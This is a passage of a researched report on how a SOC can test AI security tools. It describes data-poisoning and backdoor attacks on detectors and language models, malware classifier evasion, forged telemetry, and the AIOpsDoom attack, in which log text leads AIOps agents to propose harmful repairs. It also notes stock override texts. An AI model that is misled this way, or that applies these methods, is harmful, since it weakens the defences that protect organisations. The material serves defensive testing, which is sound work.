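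Eleven vendors took part, including CrowdStrike, ESET, Sophos and Trend Micro. Techzine reports 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023 and 19 in 2024. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed their withdrawal that September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*. They said the programme took too many resources. The round therefore gives a SOC no results for Microsoft's Defender, the product that disabled all 18 accounts in Enriquez's test.

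*EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, describes MITRE's evaluation as an open-book test. MITRE announces months in advance which group it will imitate, so vendors can set up their products for that group. Vendors can also change the settings during the test, and MITRE marks any detection that depended on a change. Such a detection shows that the vendor can make the product notice a known attack, but not that the product would have noticed it in a customer's network.

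MITRE publishes what each product reported at each step and gives no overall scores or rankings, so any "100% detection" in an advertisement was calculated by someone else, usually the vendor. An analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warns that vendors who claim 100% are probably showing only their favourable results or using settings that nobody would use in practice. Field Effect (2026), a security vendor, says that it produced useful detections for 100% of the attack steps in 2024 and that it doesn't adjust its product for the test. Even if that is right, its announcement gives no false-positive rate, so a reader can't tell how many harmless actions the product would also have flagged. According to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, MITRE found in the same round that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates,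 meaning that they flagged harmless activity more readily than attacks.

In May, the Austrian testing organisation AV-Comparatives (2026) published a test of endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. The testers ran a 14-stage intrusion against each product with its blocking features switched off, and recorded whether each step raised an alert or only left telemetry for someone to find. They also ran ordinary administrative work to see how many alerts it triggered, which is useful because administrators and intruders often use the same commands. Nine products passed, including Palo Alto Networks' Cortex XDR Pro. AV-Comparatives doesn't name the products that failed, so a product missing from the list may have failed or never entered.

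AV-Comparatives gives a clearer denominator for its other test, an endpoint prevention and response test with 50 attack scenarios. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed it in September.

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined PIVOT, a programme from the British tester SE Labs, while MITRE's evaluations face changes. If the large vendors end up in different programmes, buyers will find it harder to compare the vendors. MITRE's results are already hard to compare from year to year because it has changed its measures several times.

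Neither MITRE's announcement of its 2025 round nor AV-Comparatives' account of its EDR test mentions poisoned training data, falsified telemetry or prompt injection. A detailed test plan could include one of these attacks, but the testers would probably have advertised something so new.

The tests also provide little information about LLM analysts. AV-Comparatives says that vendors increasingly use AI to summarise detections and make them easier to read, but it doesn't describe any check on whether the summaries are correct. A product could pass because its sensors detected every step of an intrusion, even if its LLM analyst then closed the resulting alert as routine.

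### Testing on the SOC's own data

A SOC therefore has to measure some things itself. Computer Weekly's *AI claims are cheap* advises buyers to run a pilot in their own environment and to ask vendors for both false-positive and false-negative data. The research on tests that overstate a tool's performance suggests that the pilot should use events from after the tool's last training date, keep harmless and malicious events in their natural proportions, and include the doubtful cases. The SOC should also run its existing detection rules on the same events, since a simple rule may do as well as the new tool.

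Another reason to test an LLM analyst on recent cases is that the public text it was trained on probably includes write-ups of famous intrusions. If a SOC tests the model on one of those intrusions, the model may reproduce the answer from the write-up. The SOC's own recent cases are safer, as long as the vendor hasn't used them for training.

The SOC can count false alarms fairly easily by running the tool in shadow mode and having analysts check what it flags. Secure.com's blog post recommends re-checking only the cases where the tool and the analysts disagree. This saves time but, as with CrowdStrike's accuracy rating, it hides any mistake that both have made, so someone should also take a fresh look at a random sample of the cases where they agree.

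Counting missed attacks is much harder. In the worked example, the tool misses one malicious event a day and leaves it among nearly 999,000 harmless ones. An analyst who reviewed 1,000 of these events at random every day would find a missed attack about once in 1,000 days, on average. A SOC can't wait that long, so it has to stage its own attacks and count how many the tool catches, though a few trials give only a rough estimate of its detection rate.

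The result depends heavily on which attacks the test simulates. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) presents data from Picus, a company that sells such simulations, on security controls in real corporate networks. On average, the controls blocked 69% of simulated attacker actions, but only 37% when the simulation started with an intruder already inside. Picus also tested several uses of Mimikatz, a well-known tool for stealing passwords. The controls blocked 94% of attempts at its best-known use, copying credentials from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins, but only 3% of attempts to read credentials from the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

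Picus has an interest in finding gaps, and its figures cover whole sets of defences, not only AI tools. Still, a SOC that tested only the best-known version would record a 94% block rate and miss the 3%. It should record a separate rate for each technique, because an intruder can choose the one the tool handles worst.

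## Testing for poisoned training data, labels and baselines

Good scores on clean data don't rule out poisoning. An attacker who has written some of the training data often wants the tool to fail on only a few files or one kind of traffic, so the tool's other results barely change. A SOC therefore has to test separately for poisoning in everything the tool learns from.

### How a few examples change a model

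A spam filter shows the mechanism well because its arithmetic is simple. SpamBayes, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* in 2008, scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Let $s_w$ be the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word $w$, and $h_w$ the share of legitimate messages that do. The word's score is

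$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

A score near 1 suggests spam, and a score near 0 suggests legitimate mail. The filter classifies a message by combining the scores of its most informative words.

Suppose a company trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A supplier's name appears in 20 of the legitimate messages and 2 of the spam, so its spam score is 0.09. An attacker then sends 100 junk messages containing the name. Staff correctly mark them as spam, the filter retrains, and the score rises to 0.83. (SpamBayes also pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, which this example leaves out.) The supplier's next invoice is now more likely to land in the spam folder, although every label in the training set is correct.

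An attacker can send junk mail that contains a whole dictionary, so that a spam filter trained on it treats almost every word as a sign of spam and misfiles mail of all kinds. Users soon complain about this broad degradation. If the junk mail contains only the likely words of a competitor's bid, the result is a targeted misclassification, in which the filter misfiles the bid but otherwise works normally.

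A backdoor is more flexible because the attacker can add the same trigger, such as an unusual combination of file properties, to any malware. The attacker first puts this trigger into training examples that the model will learn to classify as harmless, so that the model associates the trigger with harmless files. Unlike altering a file after training to escape detection, this attack changes the model itself.

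All three attacks solve the same problem. The attacker chooses a set $P$ of at most $k$ poison samples from $F$, the samples they are able to submit, knowing that the defender will retrain on them together with the honest data $D$:

$$\max_{P \subseteq F,\; |P| \le k} H\big(\hat\theta(P)\big) \quad\text{where}\quad \hat\theta(P) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

$L$ measures how badly a model fits its training data, $\hat\theta(P)$ is the retrained model, and $H$ is the harm that model does. For broad degradation, $H$ is the error rate on ordinary data. For a targeted attack, it is the error on one chosen item. For a backdoor, it is the share of malware carrying the trigger that the model misses, with a penalty for any loss of accuracy that the defender might notice. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) credits this two-level formulation to Mei and Zhu in 2015.

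The exact problem is hard to solve because each candidate set requires a new round of training, so attackers use approximations. SpamBayes is an exception because adding one word to a message doesn't change another word's score, so the best broad attack includes every possible word. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. The paper acknowledges that this is usually unrealistic, but the assumption gives defenders a worst case to plan for. Defenders can limit $k$ in the formula by capping how much any one contributor supplies, and shrink $F$ by restricting what they accept.

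### How much poison the experiments needed

Nelson and colleagues trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total. Each contained 90,000 words that are common in online discussion groups. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the messages were enormous. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and a simple check on message length would have caught them.

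The targeted version used 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in an email, the filter classified 60% of the 20 target emails differently than it had before the attack.

Detectors that learn normal behaviour without labels are vulnerable too. In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) studied a detector on traffic from Abilene, an American research network with 12 main sites. PCA, or principal component analysis, finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in the data, and the detector flags traffic that doesn't fit them. The simulated attacker added uneven junk traffic to one route for a week, so that large swings there became part of the normal pattern. Before the poisoning, the detector missed 4% of denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network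 with traffic. It missed 24% after the attacker increased traffic on that route by an average of 10%. When the attacker poisoned the data more slowly, increasing traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the detector missed half the attacks. The group's defence, *Antidote* (2009), replaced PCA with a method that extreme values distort less.

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied a setting closer to how vendors train the classifiers in endpoint products. Vendors often take samples from platforms where anyone can submit a file and antivirus engines supply the labels. An attacker can't choose those labels, so the researchers put the trigger into harmless programs, which the engines would correctly label as harmless. They used EMBER, a public dataset with 600,000 labelled training files, each described by 2,351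 numbers. To find the features that most influenced the verdict, they used a technique called SHAP.

A model trained with 6,000 poisoned files (1% of its training set) caught fewer than 3% of malicious files carrying an eight-feature trigger. A model trained on clean data had caught all of the same files without the trigger. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1%, so a buyer testing it on clean files would have found nothing wrong.

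That attacker could give the eight features any values found in harmless files. A real attacker needs programs that still run, which left the researchers with 17 features they could edit reliably. With these features and the same 1% of poison, the model still detected 56% of triggered malware. An attacker who also lacked access to the model and had only a fifth of the training data reduced detection by about 11% with 1% poison and about 40% with 4%. The changes also broke some of the malware, and only 61–66% of the successfully altered malicious files still worked as intended in a sandbox.

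These experiments are old, but poisoning still works on newer models. *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, which would be ten records in a set of one million, created backdoors in neural networks that classify network connections. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) reports backdoor success rates above 99% in several settings against a malware classifier used on its own.

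Getting poisoned data into the training set may be the harder part. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) notes that researchers consider backdoors difficult to inject into intrusion detectors. In its scenario, the attacker must insert the trigger and change the label, perhaps by uploading a corrupted dataset to a public site or bribing a data-labeling company.

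In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026) found it hard to make poison that was both effective and inconspicuous. They lowered a malware detector's recall with small changes to the list of outside functions that a program uses, but a filter built from several similar models caught up to 95.6% of their attempts. Even at that rate, 264 of 6,000 poisoned files would get through, so a defender needs to know how much 264 files could weaken the detector.

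### The 250-document experiment

LLM analysts are built on language models trained on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

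Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

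The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a general model to a job. This held when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. If a vendor fine-tunes a model on customers' cases, a large number of honest cases may not offset a fixed number of poisoned ones.

The main backdoor only made the model write gibberish after it read the trigger. Another switched its output from English to German, and the fine-tuning backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. None of them made a model close an alert about a real intrusion or disable an account. The researchers say that such behaviour might need more poisoned examples, and they didn't test whether the backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models normally receive. Continued training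 on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. The result is therefore good evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make an LLM analyst act against its SOC.

A backdoor that only makes a model output gibberish could still help an intruder if the software that reads the output handles it badly. A playbook might send an unreadable verdict to a person, or it might treat the verdict as "nothing found" and close the alert. A SOC can test this without a backdoor by passing a meaningless verdict to the playbook and checking what happens to the alert.

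### Labels that vendors copy

In 2010 Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, ran an experiment to show that its rivals were copying its detections. It arranged for harmless files to be submitted to VirusTotal, then marked them as malicious. Softpedia's *Kaspersky Lab Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Discredit Competitors* reports that 14 other antivirus engines went on to mark them as malicious too.

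Accounts differ. Kaspersky's statement, quoted in *Kaspersky Accused of Creating Fake Malware to Trip Up Competitors*, mentions 20 files, while a Reuters report carried by the Lincoln Daily News mentions ten. Krebs on Security (2015) attributes the ten files to a German computer magazine. In interviews cited in the same article, the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, said both companies had looked for ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted shared data.

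Because engines can copy each other, it is unsafe to treat each engine's verdict as independent evidence. If one engine wrongly flags a file as malicious and 14 others copy it, the file has 15 votes but only one company has judged it. That is well above the four votes that TESSERACT, the Android study, required to count a file as malicious, but short of the 40 that EMBER required.

An outside attacker may be able to corrupt training labels. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues describe "label spoofing", in which someone adds a small malicious-looking pattern to a harmless Android app so that antivirus engines label it as malware. A model trained on those labels may then learn to flag legitimate software, which could lead a security tool to act against it. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) also exploits differences between what antivirus programs and learned detectors classify as malicious.

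The same files can strengthen or weaken a model depending on their labels. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) sets up an experiment in which a separate classifier labels disguised malware before it enters the training set. Retraining teaches the model to detect disguised malware if the classifier labels every file correctly, but to ignore it if the classifier labels every file harmless.

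ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes a case from outside the laboratory. Researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used an automatic code-rewriting tool to turn a ransomware file into many variants, which then appeared on VirusTotal. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, records that the variants didn't always run but still received the same family label. A copy of the original entry, Hack Liberty's *added VirusTotal case-study*, makes the stronger claims that most wouldn't run and that they poisoned the data used to identify the family. The case shows that strangers can get broken files into shared datasets with labels attached, but it is weaker evidence that any product's detection got worse as a result.

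### When a wrong verdict becomes a lesson

A SOC can also poison its own tool by accident. Suppose an intruder signs in at night with a stolen password and opens the remote-support program that the IT department uses. The LLM analyst closes the alert as routine maintenance, and a tired human analyst approves the decision. The verdict goes into the case history, and the detection model's next round of training uses it as an example of harmless behaviour. The LLM analyst may also save a note that night-time support sessions are normal for this account.

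The next night, the agent finds the earlier case and closes the new alert more quickly. After two weeks there are 14 similar cases in the history, all closed as harmless. Thirteen of them rest on the first mistake, so the history looks like stronger evidence than it is.

An intruder could start this loop deliberately with staged activity or an injected sentence. Poisoning an agent's memory may take much less material than poisoning its training data, since the agent can act on a single note retrieved at the right moment. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) addresses a similar risk in intrusion detectors that look up stored knowledge before they decide.

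To keep the tool's verdicts from reinforcing one another, the SOC should record which earlier cases each verdict relied on. A verdict that relied on an earlier case shouldn't count as new evidence for that case's verdict. Before a verdict becomes a training label, it should have some evidence that the tool didn't produce, such as confirmation from the employee whose account was involved, obtained through a channel the intruder couldn't intercept.

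The SOC can test how a wrong verdict affects later decisions by planting one in a copy of the system, replaying a week of alerts and counting the decisions that change. It should then delete the verdict and replay the alerts again. If some of those decisions are still wrong, the tool has copied the mistake into other notes or into the model, and deleting the original entry after a real incident wouldn't be enough.

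### A baseline that an intruder can raise

An anomaly detector that keeps learning can be poisoned without any labels at all. Suppose a server normally sends 100 MB of data a day, and an alarm sounds when a day's traffic reaches 1.5 times the baseline. The tool updates the baseline daily, giving the new value a weight of 0.1:

$$B_{t+1} = 0.9\,B_t + 0.1\,x_t$$

Here $B_t$ is the baseline on day $t$ and $x_t$ is that day's traffic. An attacker who keeps traffic just under the alarm threshold makes $x_t$ almost equal to $1.5B_t$, so the new baseline is about $0.9B_t + 0.15B_t = 1.05B_t$. The baseline and the alarm threshold both rise by about 5% a day.

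| Days of poisoning | Baseline | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 MB | 150 MB |
| 10 | 163 MB | 244 MB |
| 20 | 265 MB | 398 MB |
| 30 | 432 MB | 648 MB |
| 39 | 670 MB | 1,006 MB |

After about 39 days, the server can send 1,000 MB in a day without an alarm. On the first day, the same amount would have been more than six times the threshold. The extra traffic over those 39 days, about 13,000 MB in total, could itself consist of stolen files.

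Some detectors learn only from data that raised no alarm. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) assumes this of detectors that monitor sensor readings in industrial plants, such as the water level in a tank. This restriction forces an attacker to make changes gradually, but the paper's attack already does that.

Comparing traffic with a frozen baseline quickly exposes an attacker who is gradually raising the moving one. The security operations center (SOC) keeps a copy of the baseline from a period it trusts and never updates that copy automatically. If the frozen baseline is 100 MB, its threshold stays at 150 MB. When the attacker sends nearly 157.5 MB on the second day, the transfer exceeds the frozen threshold even though it is still under the moving one.

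Legitimate growth will also cross the frozen threshold, for example when the company adds customers or moves its backups. Someone should therefore find out what caused each crossing before the SOC sets a new reference. The method still misses an intruder who stays below 150 MB indefinitely, or one who was already active when the SOC recorded the reference. According to *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026), studies of detectors that learn continuously don't fully cover the second case, where the original "normal" data is already contaminated.

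### Tests and their blind spots

A provenance check should come first because it takes the least work. The tester needs access to the training data. They record who supplied and labelled each sample, then look for large batches from one contributor, near-duplicates and labels that all trace back to one engine. In the McAfee case, the variants all had the same compile time, the kind of clue this check can find. But it can't find poison from a trusted contributor who was deceived. Checking the labels doesn't help against the attack by Severi and colleagues either, since their poisoned files were harmless programs with correct labels.

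The next step is to poison a copy of the model deliberately. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) offers a simple protocol, although it tests image classifiers:

1. Train a model on the untouched data and record its scores.
2. Retrain it separately on copies that contain different amounts of poison.
3. Score each model on a clean test set and on a second set that contains the trigger.

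That study used poison shares of 5%, 10% and 20%. A test of a security tool should start far lower, at 0.001% or a handful of samples, and record both the number and the share of poisoned samples. Such a test shows how easily the attacks tried could poison this type of model, but not whether the version in service is already poisoned.

The same idea can help screen new samples. Nelson and colleagues trained small spam filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that caused too many extra errors. The test caught every dictionary-attack message without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against targeted attacks because the email the attacker wanted to block wasn't in the set used to count errors. A vendor can narrow this gap by adding software that customers can't do without, such as invoicing programs and administrators' tools, to that set, but it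 can't include every future target.

Filters that look for unusual samples have a similar weakness. Severi and colleagues tested three, and when the trigger was conspicuous, the best one removed all 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 11,000 harmless ones. It found only 204 of the 6,000 when the trigger blended in with ordinary software. But the stealthier attack was also much weaker, and the simpler of their two models still detected 83% of the malware carrying the trigger.

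Comparing the tool with a model trained only on trusted data can reveal poison that these filters miss. The tester runs both models on recent files and investigates any file they disagree on. Many disagreements won't be caused by poison, because the trusted dataset is usually smaller and the second model is worse at recognising new software. The comparison will also miss the poison if the test files don't contain the trigger, or if the same poison reached both datasets.

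A tester can search for the trigger directly by making small changes to malicious samples and looking for one that repeatedly changes the verdict to "harmless". Trying every combination is infeasible because there are about $2 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose eight of EMBER's 2,351 features, even before choosing their values. The search becomes more practical if it covers only features that an attacker can edit without breaking the file. Severi and colleagues could change 17 such features, which leaves 24,310 ways to choose eight, though each combination still has many possible values.

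Spelter and colleagues use limited changes of this kind to locate the features involved in a backdoor. They then compare the model's behaviour with that of a distilled baseline (a second model trained to reproduce another model's outputs), and clean the data or remove the affected parts of the network. A search that finds no trigger doesn't rule one out, because the tester may have looked in the wrong place.

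### What a buyer can test without the training data

Most SOCs never see their vendor's training data, so they can't check its provenance or retrain the model. They can still run a fixed set of their own business programs, administrators' scripts and known malware through the product after every update, and investigate any verdict that changes. They should keep this set out of the vendor's sample-sharing programme, because the vendor may otherwise use it to train the next version. The comparison won't reveal a backdoor that was already present in the first version tested, or one whose trigger isn't in the set.

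A second product from another vendor is a rough substitute for a model trained on trusted data. It is more useful if the vendors get their labels from different sources, since two products that copy the same feed will both repeat its mistakes.

The SOC has much more control over what the tool learns after installation. In a separate test environment, the SOC can raise a traffic baseline by 5% a day, mark a staged intrusion as harmless, or save a false note to the agent's memory. It can then measure how much the tool's later verdicts change and how long it takes to restore them. It should also check that the test environment doesn't share learning with the live system or other customers.

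For the rest, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's answers. The buyer should ask how much one contributor can add to the training data, whether labels come from other companies' products, whether other customers' verdicts influence the buyer's tool, and how quickly the vendor can remove a bad batch and retrain. A vendor that has poisoned a copy of its model should be able to say how many samples it took to change the verdicts. If the vendor has never tried this, neither it nor the buyer knows how much poisoned data the model can tolerate, even if the model scores well on clean data.

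## Testing against falsified files and telemetry

A tool with clean training data can still reach the wrong verdict if an attacker falsifies the evidence it reads. The attacker might disguise a file, behave like an administrator, stop a sensor from reporting or make an innocent party look guilty. These attacks don't require giving the tool instructions, so filters that look for disguised instructions offer little protection.

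### Malware that scored like a game

In July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they found that it relied heavily on strings (pieces of text inside a program) and was strongly biased in favour of one game. SC Media attributes the bias to Cylance's programmers, who had whitelisted some of the game's files, perhaps to prevent false alarms. The researchers added strings from the game to the end of malicious files.

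The added text didn't stop the malware from working, but it changed the score. Suppose a much simpler model adds up points for each feature and blocks any file that scores above zero. A malicious file scores 6. If the game's strings are worth −9, adding them lowers the score to −3 and the file gets through, although all its suspicious features are still there.

Skylight reported that the method worked on all of the top ten malware samples for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384. Cylance disputed the researchers' term "universal bypass" and measured a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to the CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

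Cylance released a fix within three days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published strings from working but thought the remaining features would almost certainly still let attackers evade the model. It based that prediction on attacks against image-recognition models and knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder. The backdoor experiment by Severi and colleagues a year later suggests that the structure makes them somewhat harder, since they could reliably edit only a few features without breaking programs.

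The case doesn't show how well today's products work, but a SOC can use its method. A tester takes malware that the tool detects, appends text from harmless software, confirms in a sandbox that the files still run, and counts how many verdicts change. The SOC should also ask how the vendor makes exceptions for legitimate programs. Malware can exploit a model that has learned to favour anything resembling a legitimate program, but not an exception that applies only to a file with an exact digital fingerprint. The center advises customers to have another system, such as a mail server or web proxy, check the same downloads as a backup.

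### Attacks made of ordinary events

An intruder doesn't need to disguise anything if each step already looks normal. Suppose an intruder with an administrator's stolen password signs in, opens the remote-support program, lists the shared folders and copies a backup. The administrator did all of these things last month. The order and timing are unusual, though, because the administrator never copies a backup minutes after opening a support session.

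A detector that only counts events may miss an attack that is visible only in their order. *NLLog* (2026), which describes an anomaly detector for SOCs, explicitly excludes such attacks from its scope. Its detector measures which events occur and how often, so the paper recommends running it alongside one that considers their order. A buyer should ask every vendor to state just as clearly what its product can't detect.

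To test whether a tool can detect an attacker who imitates administrators, a SOC can stage an intrusion using only commands that its administrators ran in the past month. It should also have an administrator run the same commands for a legitimate reason. A tool that flags both is treating the commands themselves as suspicious, and would raise frequent false alarms during normal work.

### Missing records and too many alerts

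*NLLog* also assumes that the attacker can't disable logging. An intruder who controls a laptop may be able to do so by stopping its EDR sensor or cutting the sensor's connection. The SIEM then receives nothing, just as it would if the laptop were switched off.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends comparing the events a client sent with those that arrived. If records are numbered consecutively and the SIEM receives 4,101 followed by 4,180, then 78 are missing. An intruder who controls the machine might falsify the numbering, so the SOC also needs a check from outside it. For example, if the network equipment still carries traffic from a laptop whose sensor has stopped reporting, something is wrong with the sensor.

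The damage depends on which records disappear. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *APTInvestBench*, rebuilt 56 intrusions from published reports, generated 16.4 million log records around them, and hid some of the records from AI investigators. In the ten intrusions they studied most closely, the full set of records was enough to establish 97.3% of the attacker's actions. Endpoint records alone could establish 85.3%, but network records alone only 37.3%. A SOC that lost its endpoint sensors would lose the evidence for most of what an intruder did, even if its network logs were complete.

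An attacker can also create too many alerts. Govind Rammurthy, chief executive of the security vendor eScan, argues in the *Financial Express* that someone could trigger hundreds of false alerts over several weeks, then begin the real attack once analysts stop responding. The tool would be right to flag each piece of activity as suspicious, but its alerts would become useless. His article makes the attack plausible, but it includes no cases or measurements and doesn't show that anyone has used it.

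Testing a tool against a flood of suspicious events is fairly easy. The SOC stages one intrusion, then repeats it with twice, ten times and a hundred times the usual number of suspicious events in the background. It records when the tool stops finding the intrusion and when analysts stop opening the alert. *LLM-enabled Applications* suggests watching for a single source that dominates the data, which would expose a crude flood but not one from thousands of addresses.

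### Blaming an innocent party

In October 2024, an attacker got other people's automatic defences to act against Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that lets people use the internet anonymously. The attacker sent connection requests to computers across the internet, forging the sender's address on each so that it appeared to come from a Tor relay. Osservatorio Nessuno's *Censorship attack against the Tor network* (2024) reports that the attacker deliberately targeted honeypots (decoy machines that attract intruders) and networks whose intrusion detectors send abuse complaints, sometimes automatically.

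The complaints went to the companies that host the relays, and CyberInsider's *Tor relays targeted in IP spoofing campaign causing widespread disruptions* reports that some hosts suspended or restricted servers. The Tor Project's *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024) reports that only a few relays went offline temporarily and Tor's users noticed nothing, though many operators had to answer for traffic they hadn't sent. This case involved automatic rules, not AI, but any tool that blocks addresses can make the same mistake.

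The intrusion detectors recorded the packets correctly, but the sender's address was false. Someone who forges an address normally can't complete a connection, because the reply goes to the forged address. Yet Osservatorio Nessuno says the complaints alleged failed logins over SSH, which require a completed connection. If forged requests were the only evidence, no one could have observed the failed logins alleged in those complaints.

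Relay operators learned what had happened from records that the attacker couldn't write. Their own traffic showed that most of the relays had made no SSH connections. Some relays were also receiving replies to requests they had never sent. One commenter on the Tor Project's post counted 431 such replies at one relay, 66 at another and none at machines that had never run a relay.

One attacker's forged packets caused all the complaints, so they weren't independent evidence even though they came from many networks. The same problem can arise inside a company if the firewall, intrusion detector and SIEM all report the same false address.

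When the check is enforced, the defence agents in *PocketAgents* (2026) can act only on entities that appear in the telemetry. This stops an agent from blocking an address it has made up, but it would still allow the agent to block an innocent party whose address a forged packet has put into the telemetry. A better rule is to require a completed connection before treating an address as the source of an attack, with a cap on automatic blocking in case the rule fails. A SOC can test the rule and the cap on an isolated network by forging requests that appear to come from a machine standing in for an important supplier.

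### False diagnoses in error logs

Forged evidence can also be an explanation. AIOps, short for AI for IT operations, includes agents that read telemetry to find out why a system is failing and then suggest or carry out a repair. An outsider can mislead these agents without any access to the logs, as Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, a paper for the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Their automated attack, AIOpsDoom, works in five steps:

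1. It explores a public website and lists the places that accept input.
2. It sends requests that are likely to fail, such as requests for pages or users that don't exist. Applications often log the details of a failed request, so the attacker's text ends up in the telemetry.
3. The text gives a plausible but false cause for the errors, along with a repair that fits it.
4. The failed requests trigger an alarm, which activates the agent. In the main experiments, the alarm threshold was 100 web errors in 60 seconds.
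5. The agent looks for the cause of the errors, finds the attacker's explanation in the logs and proposes the attacker's repair.

The repair makes the system easier to attack. It might install software from a source the attacker controls, roll back to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. This comes close to prompt injection because the text recommends an action, but the text doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task. It contains a diagnosis and a repair, which are what the agent is looking for.

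The researchers tested 36 configurations, combining three test applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs. They ran each configuration five times, for 180 trials, and counted the attack as successful when the agent proposed the attacker's repair. A separate language model judged the results, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgments they checked by hand. On average, the attack succeeded 90% of the time.

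| What varied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Language model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, new software source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The hotel application was harder to attack because outsiders could influence only the web addresses in its traces, and encoding those addresses garbled the attacker's text. The attack also worked when the agent inspected the system on a schedule instead of in response to an alarm, succeeding in 11 of 15 runs against the most resistant combination of agent and model.

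For comparison, the researchers used the same route to deliver ten standard injection texts, such as demands to ignore all previous instructions. None succeeded, even in the configuration that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of these runs and usually ignored it in the rest. Of three products and research tools that detect prompt injection, two missed all the false diagnoses and the third caught 15%. A SOC that tests its tool only with well-known injection texts could therefore get a perfect result and still have a tool that accepts plausible false diagnoses.

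Agents often made the attacker's false claims more convincing. In one demonstration, the attacker planted text blaming the web server, and the agent looked up the server's exact version, which the attacker hadn't supplied, and included it in the diagnosis. Someone reviewing the proposed repair could confirm the version and then trust the rest of the diagnosis. Human approval offers less protection if the reviewer checks only the details and not where the diagnosis came from.

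These experiments tested IT-operations agents, not SOC tools, and used models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4.1 resisted the attack somewhat better than GPT-4o, so current models may do better still, but the paper has no evidence on them. Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to transfer readily to AI-driven SOCs, but leave testing this to future work. In a SOC, an attacker might plant a log entry that attributes a burst of errors to an approved security scan. An LLM analyst should be less likely to accept such text than an agent looking for ordinary faults, but the explanation would still give it an easy reason to close the alert.

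The paper also mentions that agents often read only a window of recent telemetry. An attacker can therefore also use a flood of records to push evidence out of that window. If an agent retrieves the latest 1,000 records and the attacker causes 5,000 errors after breaking in, the agent won't see the records of the break-in, even though they still exist.

### Hiding what outsiders wrote

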